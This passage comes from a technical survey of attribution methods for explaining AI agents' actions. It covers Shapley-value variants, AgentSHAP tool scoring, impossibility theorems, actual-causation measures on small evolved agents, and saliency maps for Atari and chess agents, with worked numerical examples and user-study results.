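With conditional averages, the sensor adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.16 if it comes second, which averages to 0.28. The lamp adds 0.24 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.12. With unconditional averages, the sensor adds 0.4 in either order and the lamp adds nothing.

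Both columns satisfy all four axioms. Nullity guarantees a score of zero only for an input that never changes v, and with conditional averages the lamp changes v because it carries information about the sensor. The axioms therefore determine how to divide the credit once v is fixed, but they don't guarantee that the policy uses every input with a nonzero score. The lamp's share grows as the lamp agrees with the sensor more often. At 95% agreement, conditional averaging gives the lamp 0.18 and the sensor 0.22, and if the two always agree, each gets 0.20.

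Beechey and colleagues, who mainly use conditional averages, warn that their scores "do not reveal causal mechanisms" and that any causal reading needs a separate test. They also report that in an earlier paper they accidentally swapped the scores for a simulated taxi's x and y coordinates. Their discussion of the swapped scores was not entirely wrong, but it misrepresented the coordinates' contributions because it considered only some of the combinations of inputs that go into a Shapley value. So a plausible explanation of a score is weak evidence that the score is correct.

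Averaging these scores over many steps doesn't produce a useful global score. Beechey and colleagues prove that, when the scores are computed with conditional averages, each input's score for a given action averages to zero across the states the agent visits. The robot's sensor raises the probability of braking when it is on and lowers it when it is off, and these effects cancel in the average.

Similar inputs also make scores unstable when developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete. If two inputs are interchangeable in the data, any model that relies more on one has an equally accurate counterpart that relies more on the other. In simulations with two equally important inputs, their order flipped in nearly half of the comparisons.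 Another way of averaging didn't help, although the tested software only approximates the theoretical alternative. This instability doesn't prevent scores from explaining a recorded action, because the policy that took it is fixed. But if the lamp and sensor nearly always agree, one training run could produce a robot that reads the sensor and another run one that reads the lamp, so scores for one robot may not apply to the other.

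### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* proposes a third way to define v for incomplete inputs:

v(C) = E[π(S, a) | do(S_C = s_C)]

Here the intervention takes place in the world, before the inputs reach the policy, so the average includes any effect that one input has on the action by changing another input. Unconditional averages leave out these indirect effects.

The paper considers a model that uses only one of two correlated inputs, and four possible reasons for the correlation. If the used input affects the unused one, or if both have a common cause, setting the unused input doesn't change the used one, so the unused input gets no credit. If the unused input affects the used one, or if each affects the other, the unused input gets credit for its indirect effect. Conditional averages give the unused input the same credit in all four cases, while unconditional averages always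 give it none.

The robot's lamp and sensor both respond to obstacles and don't affect each other, so the causal Shapley value is 0 for the lamp and 0.40 for the sensor. If the lamp's light instead triggered the sensor, with the same 80% agreement and no common cause, switching on the lamp would raise the probability of braking from 0.5 to 0.74. The causal Shapley values would then be 0.12 for the lamp and 0.28 for the sensor. The policy still wouldn't read the lamp, so the lamp's 0.12 would measure only its effect through the sensor. The method can report this indirect effect separately from direct ones.

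In an example with real data, a model predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012, and the temperature was about 13 °C on both days. Unconditional Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to the temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, which affects the temperature, and so distinguished a cool day in October from a mild one in December. The unconditional scores correctly describe what the model did with its inputs, while the causal scores describe how the season and the weather themselves affect the prediction.

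To get this additional information, the investigator must supply at least a partial order of causes and effects. For inputs with no clear order, the investigator must also say whether they are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect each other. Data alone usually can't settle this, and a wrong assumption leads to wrong scores.

A related variant averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the lamp triggers the sensor, only one order remains. The lamp then gets 0.24, which includes full credit for its indirect effect, and the sensor gets 0.16. *Causal Shapley Values* shows that this variant is sensitive to assumptions that should make no difference. For a model that computes exclusive-or, the two inputs normally have Shapley values of ¼ each. Placing one before the other changes these to 0 and ½, even if the causal link between them has zero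 strength. Scoring recorded runs by adding inputs only in the order they arrived has the same weakness.

### The cost of considering every combination

An exact calculation needs v(C) for all 2ⁿ sets of inputs, which is 1,024 sets for ten inputs and about 69 billion for 36. Each v(C) is also an average over states, so the computing time is proportional to 2ⁿ times the number of states.

Random sampling avoids most of this work. To estimate an input's score, we put the inputs in a random order and note which ones come before it. We then draw a visited state that matches the current one on those earlier inputs, and another that also matches it on the input of interest. The action's probability in the second state minus its probability in the first is one estimate of the input's contribution, and the average of many such estimates approaches the Shapley value. Each difference lies between −1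 and 1, so 10,000 draws bring the standard error down to 0.01 or less, however many inputs there are. Finding the states is the difficult part, because in a large environment the agent's log may contain no other state that matches the current one on 20 inputs.

Samples drawn for one state also can't be reused for the next, and they become outdated when the policy changes. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) therefore trains neural networks to estimate the scores for all states at once. One network receives a state with some inputs masked and learns to predict the action probability that the policy gives for the complete state. States that look the same after masking can have different probabilities, so the network's best prediction is their average, which is v(C). A second network learns to score each input so that the scores of the inputs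 in any set C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅). A final correction divides any remaining discrepancy equally among the inputs, so that the scores satisfy efficiency.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the networks against exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states. When inputs were missing, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the action probabilities and the expected return. It also fell below 0.01 for the scores that explain the return. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large for a score such as agent B's 0.25.

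They also trained the networks on versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Each version took about 1.8 to 2.1 million updates to train, with no clear increase as the game grew. Nobody can compute exact scores for games of this size, so these runs don't show whether the scores are accurate. Convergence shows that the second network reproduces the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. The scores looked sensible in an example from the largest game, where the agent's recent guesses and the clues they produced had the most influence on its next guess, while an uninformative early guess and the empty rows had almost none.

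Errors in the first network carry over to the second, so Beechey and Şimşek also tried training the second without the first. Each time training required v(C), they instead used the action's probability in one randomly drawn state that matched the inputs in C. They prove that, despite this noise, the second network still learns the correct Shapley values if it is flexible enough and training finds the best solution. In the small game, this method halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. They have not yet tested whether any of these scores help people understand an agent.

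### Scoring an agent's tools

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applies Shapley values to the tools of a language-model agent. The method runs the agent on the same request with different sets of tools available. It compares each final response with the response that the agent gave with all its tools:

v(C) = similarity(response with the tools in C, response with all tools)

To measure similarity, the method converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists. A tool's score therefore measures how much having the tool available brings the final response closer in meaning to the original one. It doesn't measure the probability of a tool call or the quality of the response. A faulty tool that caused a wrong answer would get a high score, because removing it would change the answer.

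Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and eight tools from a public benchmark, including a calculator, a stock-price service and a Wikipedia search. Across three repetitions with nine requests and three tools, the scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 means identical proportions. When four irrelevant tools were also available, the relevant tool scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones, and ranked first for six of the seven requests. Each request was simple and had one obviously suitable tool, so the requests didn't test the combined effects for which Shapley values are most useful.

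In another test, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original response by 0.67, while removing the lowest-scoring tool lowered it by 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores already include the effect of removing each tool on its own, measured the same way.

The method tries about half of the possible sets of tools, which takes about 130 runs for eight tools instead of 256. At the same rate, 20 tools would need more than 500,000 runs, so the number of runs still grows exponentially. Sampling a fixed number of random orderings of the tools would avoid this. Horovicz also notes that the scores don't show which tools work well together, don't account for the order of the calls, and cover a single exchange, not a longer conversation.

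*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes a more basic objection to using Shapley values for agents. Perception, planning and tool use often form a chain in which each part needs the output of the one before. Most combinations of parts then fail or make no sense, so v(C) is not very informative. If an action requires all n parts, for example, each part's Shapley value is 1/n of the total, which reflects only the number of parts. The objection is weaker for tools, because an agent can usually still respond when some of its tools are missing.

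Components can also affect each other in ways that make one-at-a-time tests unreliable. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) evaluates all 32 combinations of five components in the software around a language model, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. It reports 183 cases in which a component contributed more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one. Adding whichever component helps most at each stage can therefore miss the best combination.

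### What Shapley values cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score does not in general mean that raising the input would raise the output, and that a score of zero does not in general mean that changing the input would make no difference. People often draw these conclusions when they use scores to predict the effect of changing an input.

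A robot with a single input is enough to show why. Suppose its distance reading is 10 metres and it brakes with probability 0.5. The baseline is a random draw that is equally likely to be 0 or 20 metres. With only one input, efficiency leaves no choice about the score, which must be 0.5 minus the average probability of braking at 0 and 20 metres. Three very different policies then get the same score:

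| Policy | Braking at 0 m | Braking at 10 m | Braking at 20 m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes less as the distance grows | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Brakes more as the distance grows | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ignores the distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

You cannot tell from the score alone whether a slightly longer distance would make the robot brake more often, less often or equally often. Two policies that behave identically around 10 metres can also have different scores because they behave differently at 0 or 20 metres.

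Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any method that is complete (their term for satisfying efficiency) and linear. *Linear* here means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

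The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline sometimes takes values outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, every combination of score and local behaviour occurs in some model. A test that uses only the score to decide between two local behaviours can therefore do no better than a coin flip in the worst case.

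Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues of eligibility criteria for cancer drug trials, which concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the overall survival measure. That conclusion may be true, but the theorem shows that it doesn't follow from the Shapley values.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this possibility with a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and for a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

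They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For a sample of inputs, they changed the value by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output responded. They then tested whether the scores could predict which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were nearly always close to random guessing. Methods that look only at values near the current one, such as the slope, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image tests scored individual pixels, which rarely matter on their own, so they may provide little evidence about larger inputs such as a whole object or a document.

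The theorem doesn't invalidate using Shapley values to divide the difference between the actual output and the baseline. It doesn't cover inputs with only two values, such as the robot's on/off sensor, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for discrete inputs with more than a few values. It also doesn't apply if the baseline stays within the range of changes the user wants to know about.

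*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make individual scores fail. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. For agent B, treating the whole road sign as one input gives a score of 0.5, which doesn't have to be divided arbitrarily between direction and distance. However, the score no longer shows which parts of the sign would have been enough.

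Predicting the effect of a change is still possible by other means. If the model is linear, the scores are sufficient. If the change is tiny, the slope is reliable. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. Suppose we want to know whether changing an input by up to δ can ever change the output by at least ε, and that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Testing m random values within that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

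1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ᵐ

With L = 1, an input change of up to 5% and an output change of 1%, five runs detect an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs can change together, and ten inputs need about 20,000 runs for the same reliability. Testing one specific change takes far less computation. For example, to find out whether the robot would still brake at 12 metres, an engineer can enter 12 as the distance and read off the new probability.

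## Causes of actions in simulated agents that can be analysed completely

If an agent is small enough, a computer can list its response to every possible combination of inputs, so researchers don't have to estimate how it would act. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) used agents of this kind in *When is an action caused from within?* to study how far an action was caused by the agent's sensors and how far by its memory. They looked for *actual causes*, the events that brought about one particular action. For example, saying that an obstacle reading at 10:15 made a robot brake at 10:15 is a claim about actual causation, unlike the general causal claim that obstacle readings make the robot brake.

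### Agents that catch falling blocks

Each agent sits at the bottom of a grid 35 squares wide and 16 high. In each trial, one block drifts left or right as it falls, and the agent has to catch or avoid it depending on its size. The agent has at most eight units, each either on or off: two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. A sensor is on when the block is directly above it, at any height. The hidden units can serve as memory by carrying information from one step to the next. If exactly one motor is on, the agent moves in that motor's direction; otherwise it stands still. The motors send nothing back to the other units, so each action depends only on the sensors and hidden units one step earlier.

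The agents' connections evolved through mutation and selection for success at the task. In each of three conditions, 50 populations of 100 agents evolved separately for 30,000 generations. The baseline agents had two sensors and had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. The one-sensor agents did the same task with only the left sensor. The hard-task agents had both sensors but had to catch sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3. All the agents needed some memory because a single sensor reading doesn't show which way a block is moving, and the two harder conditions required more. Juel and colleagues took the agents and the task from an earlier study, *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*.

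### How the measure picks out a cause

*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure of causation. The measure requires a table of how the agent responds to every combination of unit states, which an investigator can compile by setting the units to each combination in turn.

Every set of earlier unit states is a candidate cause of the action. With two sensors and four hidden units, there are 63 such sets. The measure asks how much more likely a candidate becomes once we know the action:

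log₂[P(candidate | action) / P(candidate)]

All combinations of unit states are equally likely before the action is known. A candidate counts as a cause only if its score is positive. For a single motor, the ratio also equals how many times more likely the motor's state becomes when the candidate's units have their actual states and all other units vary at random.

For the braking robot with its sensor and lamp both on, this measure gives the sensor 0.85 bits, the same as its leave-one-out log ratio, and gives the lamp zero. The two together also score 0.85 bits, but the measure discards any candidate cause that contains a smaller one with the same score, so the sensor is the cause. If the robot had driven on, the sensor's score would be negative and neither input would be a cause. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that in such cases the cause is either a variable missing from the model or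 genuine randomness.

When an action involves two motors, their joint state has its own cause only if it gives more information about the earlier units than the two motors give separately. To measure the excess, the investigator divides the motors and the candidate's units into independent parts in every permitted way, scores each division, and subtracts the highest of these scores from the joint score. The difference is the *irreducible information*, and the candidate with the most of it is the cause. For a single motor, the only possible division separates it from the candidate entirely, so the irreducible information is the whole log ratio.

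### One movement to the right

In Juel and colleagues' example, an agent moves right at step 15, with its first motor off and its second motor on. The cause of the first motor being off is the joint state of the second sensor and hidden unit D. Two on-off units have a 1 in 4 chance of being in any given joint state, and knowing that the motor is off raises the chance of this one to 2 in 3, a gain of 1.415 bits. The cause of the second motor being on is the joint state of the second sensor and hidden units B and C. Knowing that this motor is on raises the chance of that state from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6, a gain of 0.415 bits. The joint state of the motors has the same cause as the second motor's state, and adds 0.415 bits to the information the two motors give separately.

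The first sensor connects directly to both motors but is not part of any of these causes. When the agent moved right again at step 32, the sensor was again off, but this time it contributed. The wiring diagram therefore shows which units can affect a motor, but not which ones did on a given occasion.

To compare sensors with memory, Juel and colleagues divide each cause's bits equally among its units. In the example, the hidden units receive 1.26 of the 2.245 bits, or 56%. This equal division is only a convention, and the sensor would receive half the bits even if unit D had been almost entirely responsible for switching off the first motor. They did not score the sensors and hidden units within a cause separately because, by their definition, these parts are not causes.

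Averaged over all the distinct steps each agent went through, hidden units accounted for a larger share of the causes of actions in the one-sensor agents than in the other two groups, and those causes contained fewer units. The hard-task agents relied on hidden units about as much as the baseline agents did, but the causes of their actions contained more units and were weaker in total. Juel and colleagues attribute this to the hard-task agents having to tell more kinds of block apart with the same few movements, which made the right movement depend more on context. The density of connections to the motors hardly differed between the conditions, so counting connections would not have revealed these differences.

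### Tracing causes back in time

A hidden unit may be on only because a sensor was on a moment earlier, so a cause in memory may have come from outside the agent. Juel and colleagues therefore traced the causes of causes. They took all the units in the direct causes (in the example, the second sensor and hidden units B, C and D) and looked for the causes of those units' states one step earlier. They repeated this until only sensors remained, since the environment determines the sensors' states, or until they had gone back 15 steps.

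In both harder conditions, the chains lasted longer and were more varied than in the baseline condition. Sensors and hidden units both contributed more bits in total. The share from hidden units was larger only in the one-sensor agents, which suggests that they used memory to make up for the missing sensor.

The one-sensor results come from only the 11 of 50 populations with success rates above 80%. In the other two conditions, 49 and 48 populations reached 80%. The comparison is therefore between one-sensor agents that solved the task and nearly all agents in the other groups. Leaving out the less successful one-sensor agents affected every measure of the chains.

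It is also unclear whether the cause of a cause is always a cause of the action. Suppose a robot's right arm is damaged, so it presses a door button with its left arm. The damage caused the left-arm press, and that press opened the door, but the damage didn't cause the door to open. Juel and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Their causal chains show how the agent's earlier states led to the action, but changing an early link would not necessarily have prevented the action.

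### When either of two inputs would have been enough

Suppose a robot brakes whenever at least one of its two obstacle sensors is on, and both are on. The *but-for test* used in law asks whether the robot would have braked but for a given reading. It would have, so neither reading passes. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, propose a more permissive definition. An input's value is an actual cause of an action if it meets three conditions:

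1. The input had that value and the action occurred.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, which may differ from their actual values, changing the input would have changed the action. That setting must not prevent the action while the input keeps its actual value, even if only some of the other variables change.
3. The cause contains nothing unnecessary.

The first sensor meets these conditions. If the second sensor had been off, braking would have depended on the first. With the first sensor on, the robot brakes whether the second is on or off. The same argument applies to the second sensor, so both are causes.

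A definition of cause that considers imagined values of other variables can count too many variables as causes. Albantakis and colleagues discuss a corporal who receives orders from a major and a sergeant and follows the major's whenever the two conflict. Both order him to shoot. The sergeant's order counts as a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because it would have been decisive if the major had said nothing. An AI agent whose operator's instructions override its user's would raise the same difficulty.

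*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows investigators to hold other variables only at their actual values. Under this definition, the sergeant's order is no longer a cause, because the major did give an order. For the robot, the two sensors together are a cause, and each sensor alone is only part of a cause.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no definition into a score. An input's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the action depended on that input. An input that is not a cause scores zero. Each of the robot's sensors scores ½, because the other one would have to be off. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, each voter has a responsibility of 1/6, since five others would have to switch sides before the result depended on that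 voter. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. Unlike Shapley values, these scores don't divide a fixed total. They measure how close an input came to being decisive, not how much it changed the action's probability. Under the earlier definition of a cause, even the sergeant's order scores ½.

The information measure gives a different result. The robot brakes in three of the four possible sensor states, and each sensor is on in two of those three. Knowing that it braked therefore raises the probability that a given sensor is on from 1/2 to 2/3, a score of 0.415 bits. The two sensors together score no higher, so the measure excludes the pair. Albantakis and colleagues allow an action only one cause, so they conclude that the cause is one sensor or the other, but that it is undetermined which.

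The accounts also disagree about a robot that brakes only when both sensors are on:

| Account | Either sensor is enough | Both sensors are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's revision | The pair is the cause | Each is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ each | 1 each |
| Information measure | One of them, undetermined, 0.415 bits | The pair is the cause, 2 bits |

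Halpern's revision identifies what would have had to change to prevent the action. In cases like these, the information measure identifies a smallest set of inputs that was enough to produce it. For example, if an election is won by 8 votes to 3, any three of the winning voters are a cause under Halpern's revision, because switching their votes would have reversed the result. Under the information measure, the cause is a set of six winning voters, because six votes are enough to win.

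The difference matters for the warehouse robot that turns when its two control signals differ. Changing either signal would have stopped the turn, so each is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition. Each signal scores zero on the information measure, as it does on mutual information, but the pair scores 1 bit. Albantakis and colleagues argue that these scores better reflect how the mechanism works. But in a recorded turn the values of both signals are known, and an operator could have prevented the turn by changing just one.

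There is no agreed definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls Halpern and Pearl's definitions by far the most influential, but notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. It compares twelve definitions. Halpern writes that he can show a definition is useful, but knows of no convincing way to show that it is the right one.

### Complete knowledge and larger agents

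A complete table has no sampling error, and it covers combinations of inputs that a log would never contain. The scores also don't depend on how often each input occurs, because the calculation weights every combination equally. Albantakis and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a state's probability has no bearing on what it caused once it occurred.

The investigator still has to decide which variables can vary. Suppose four people vote, a motion needs three votes, and it passes with only the fourth person against. Together, the three votes in favour score 1.68 bits if the fourth vote could have gone either way. If the fourth person always votes no and the investigator treats that vote as fixed, the score rises to 3 bits.

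The main obstacle is the number of states. Six on-off units have 64 possible joint states, and each additional unit doubles the number of states and roughly doubles the number of candidate causes. With 40 units, the table would have about a trillion rows. Language models have far more units, and their units take many values instead of two. Halpern and Pearl's definition doesn't avoid the problem. Chockler and Halpern report that checking whether an input is a cause is NP-complete even if every variable has only two values, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Checking is harder when variables have more values. Halpern's revision lowers the complexity, but the problem remains difficult.

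Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared structural, informational and causal measures on small agents that evolved to solve a navigation task. Successful agents had different internal structures, so the comparison could separate measures that reflect the task from those that reflect how an agent works inside.

Another approach is to group units together. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) studied a block-catching agent made of 72 logic gates, which have about 5 × 10²¹ possible joint states. They grouped the gates into two sensors and five larger units, which together have 128 joint states, and treated every four gate updates as one step. When they traced the agent's movements back through individual gates, they found causes for only parts of each movement. They found a cause for the whole movement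 only among the larger units.

However, they knew the right grouping in advance because they had built each group of gates to reproduce one unit of a smaller agent. A trained neural network isn't built from a known grouping, so an investigator would first have to find one that preserves the network's behaviour.

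## Perturbation experiments on game-playing agents

An agent that plays a video game from the screen may receive thousands of pixels at every step, far too many to analyze completely. Starting in 2017, researchers therefore altered one part of the screen at a time, reran the agent's neural network and measured how its output changed.

Researchers usually presented the scores as a *saliency map*, a copy of the agent's input with brighter shading on the parts with higher scores. Most of these agents played games for the Atari 2600 home console. The first demonstrations of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn rewards, had used the same games.

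### Blurring part of the screen

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied agents that output a policy and an estimate of the reward still to come, called the *value*. To score a location on the screen, they blended a blurred copy of the current frame into the original, most strongly at that location and fading out over the surrounding pixels. They preferred blurring to covering the location with a grey square, because a square adds new colours and edges. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain.

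They then compared the outputs for the original frame with those for the blurred one:

Policy score = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

Value score = ½ (V − V′)²

Here V is the value, and zₐ is the network's raw score, or *logit*, for action a. The network turns logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which divides exp(zₐ) by the sum of the exponentials for all the actions. Greydanus and colleagues compared logits rather than probabilities because they found that logits gave sharper maps. They scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs for a frame of 80 × 80 pixels.

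A policy score of this kind is not specific to the action that the agent took. Suppose an agent has two actions with logits 2 and 0, so it takes the first with probability 0.88. Blurring three different regions could have these effects:

| Region blurred | Logits | Probability of the first action | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 0.88 | – |
| A | 3, 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
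| C | 3, −1 | 0.98 | 1 |

All three regions would be equally bright on the map, but blurring region A leaves the action probabilities unchanged, blurring B makes the first action less likely, and blurring C makes it more likely.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the agent positioned its paddle for this shot, the map highlighted little besides the paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. They didn't test this by changing how the opponent plays. The agent also has a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, so an agent that tracks the ball closely might hardly react to the blur if it saw the ball's path in earlier frames.

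Greydanus and colleagues' best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which they knew what the saliency map should highlight. They trained agents to copy an expert agent's moves, and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely move. Control agents had the same training with random hints. Both groups scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly separated the two groups in all three games, because the agents with informative hints responded strongly to the hint pixels. This shows that blurring can find a strong dependence on a small part of the screen. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that the feature it highlighted was one Greydanus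 and colleagues had planted.

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout. After watching the plain videos, 48.4% thought the agent with informative hints had the more robust strategy, and 35.5% chose the control agent. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 25.8% chose the agent with informative hints and 58.1% chose the control agent. Every student saw the plain videos first, so part of the change could come from a second viewing, but 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information after seeing the maps.

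### Masking whole objects

A map of individual pixels often highlights a vague region that contains several objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, scored objects instead. Their program found each ghost, pellet or cherry in the game Ms. Pac-Man by comparing the screen with stored pictures. It then painted over one object at a time with the background colour and calculated

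w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where s is the original screen, s₀ is the screen without the object, and a is the action that the agent chose. Q(s, a) is the *action value*, the agent's estimate of the total reward to come if it takes action a now. A positive w means that the agent expects more reward from its action with the object present, and a negative w means that it expects less.

Unlike the squared change in logits, this score has a sign and is specific to the chosen action. However, it measures how much an object changes that action's estimated value, not why the agent preferred the action to the others. If removing an object lowers the value of every action by 5, the object scores 5, even though the agent's choice stays the same.

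Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people. The participants first watched short clips of the agent playing and judged whether a set of maps came from the same clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They then predicted the agent's next move. Half saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots and half saw them as object saliency maps. Their accuracy was 56.5% and 58.0% respectively, not a significant difference. The maps did not identify the objects or show the walls of the maze, but the shading may have made up for this.

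The maps helped most when the agent did something a person would not expect. In one clip, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. 75% of the people who saw screenshots expected her to go left, while 60% of those who saw the maps correctly predicted that she would go down. But in another clip, the screenshot group did significantly better.

### SARFA

In chess, a piece can be very valuable without having much to do with the move just played. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives an example from the chess program Stockfish. Playing White, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the move, but removing her makes White's position much worse whatever White plays, so the methods of Greydanus and Iyer both highlight her.

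Puri and colleagues designed a score called SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, to avoid this. It requires only the action values before and after an input is removed. The first step is to convert the values into relative values with a softmax:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

If a is the chosen action and s′ is the state without the input, the drop in the action's relative value is

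Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a)

Subtracting the same amount from every action value leaves P unchanged, so an input that affects all actions equally has a Δp of zero.

The second step compares the other actions with one another. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies the softmax to the rest, and calculates the KL divergence D of their relative values after the removal from those before it. It converts D into a number between 0 and 1:

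K = 1 / (1 + D)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose removing an input lowers the chosen action's relative value by 0.5. If the KL divergence D is 0.25, then K is 0.8 and the score is 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62. If D is 3, then K is 0.25 and the score is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. A larger KL divergence therefore lowers this score, although it raises the measures of influence described earlier. This is because Puri and colleagues treat a large change among the other actions as a sign that the input is not relevant to the chosen action.

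Here is how this could work out for the bishop move, with invented values for three possible moves. The chosen move comes first and a rival bishop move, to b4, comes second:

| Piece removed | Values of the three moves | Drop in the chosen move's value | Δp | D | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 1 | – | – | – | – |
| White queen | −6, −8, −8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White knight | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.77 |
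| Black pawn on c6 | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The queen is three times as important as the knight when importance is measured only by the drop in value, but SARFA gives the queen a score of zero and the knight the highest score.

The pawn is a harder case because removing it doesn't affect the value of the chosen move but makes the rival move better. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant, and they introduced the KL term to lower the scores of such pieces. The term makes little difference with the numbers in the table, since the pawn would score 0.48 without it. More importantly, the pawn may be part of the reason for the choice. Someone who asks why Stockfish did not move its bishop to b4 needs to know that the pawn makes that move less attractive. SARFA helps explain what makes the chosen move good, but it can understate the influence of inputs that make the alternatives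 bad.

The relative values also aren't action probabilities, because Stockfish plays the move with the highest value. An input can therefore have a high score even if removing it wouldn't change the move. The softmax also depends on the unit of value. Converting values of 3, 1 and 1 pawns to 300, 100 and 100 hundredths of a pawn raises the chosen move's relative value from 0.79 to almost exactly 1. The formula works only for inputs that favour the chosen action. If removing an input raises the action's relative value, Δp is negative and the formula can divide by zero, as it does when Δp = −0.5 and K = 0.5.

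Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that SARFA can't show that a move depended on a square being empty, because it removes pieces but never adds them. They note that it scores each piece separately, which can give the wrong result when pieces depend on one another.

### Chess players and expert markings

To find out whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, the level of a strong club player. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods:

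| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

Players with SARFA maps solved more puzzles and solved them faster. Players with maps from either earlier method were less accurate than players with no map. Puri and colleagues write that the maps from Iyer's method were marginally better than none, but this contradicts their own figures. They had written their own version of Iyer's method, which Iyer and colleagues designed for Atari games.

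A second test used 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for this move, with disagreements settled by majority vote. SARFA matched their markings better than either earlier method, with an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning it ranked a marked piece above an unmarked one about 92% of the time. The area was still 0.92 when Puri and colleagues removed a random unmarked piece from each position and repeated the test. Using Δp or K alone gave worse results, as did combining them by an ordinary average, a geometric mean or a minimum.

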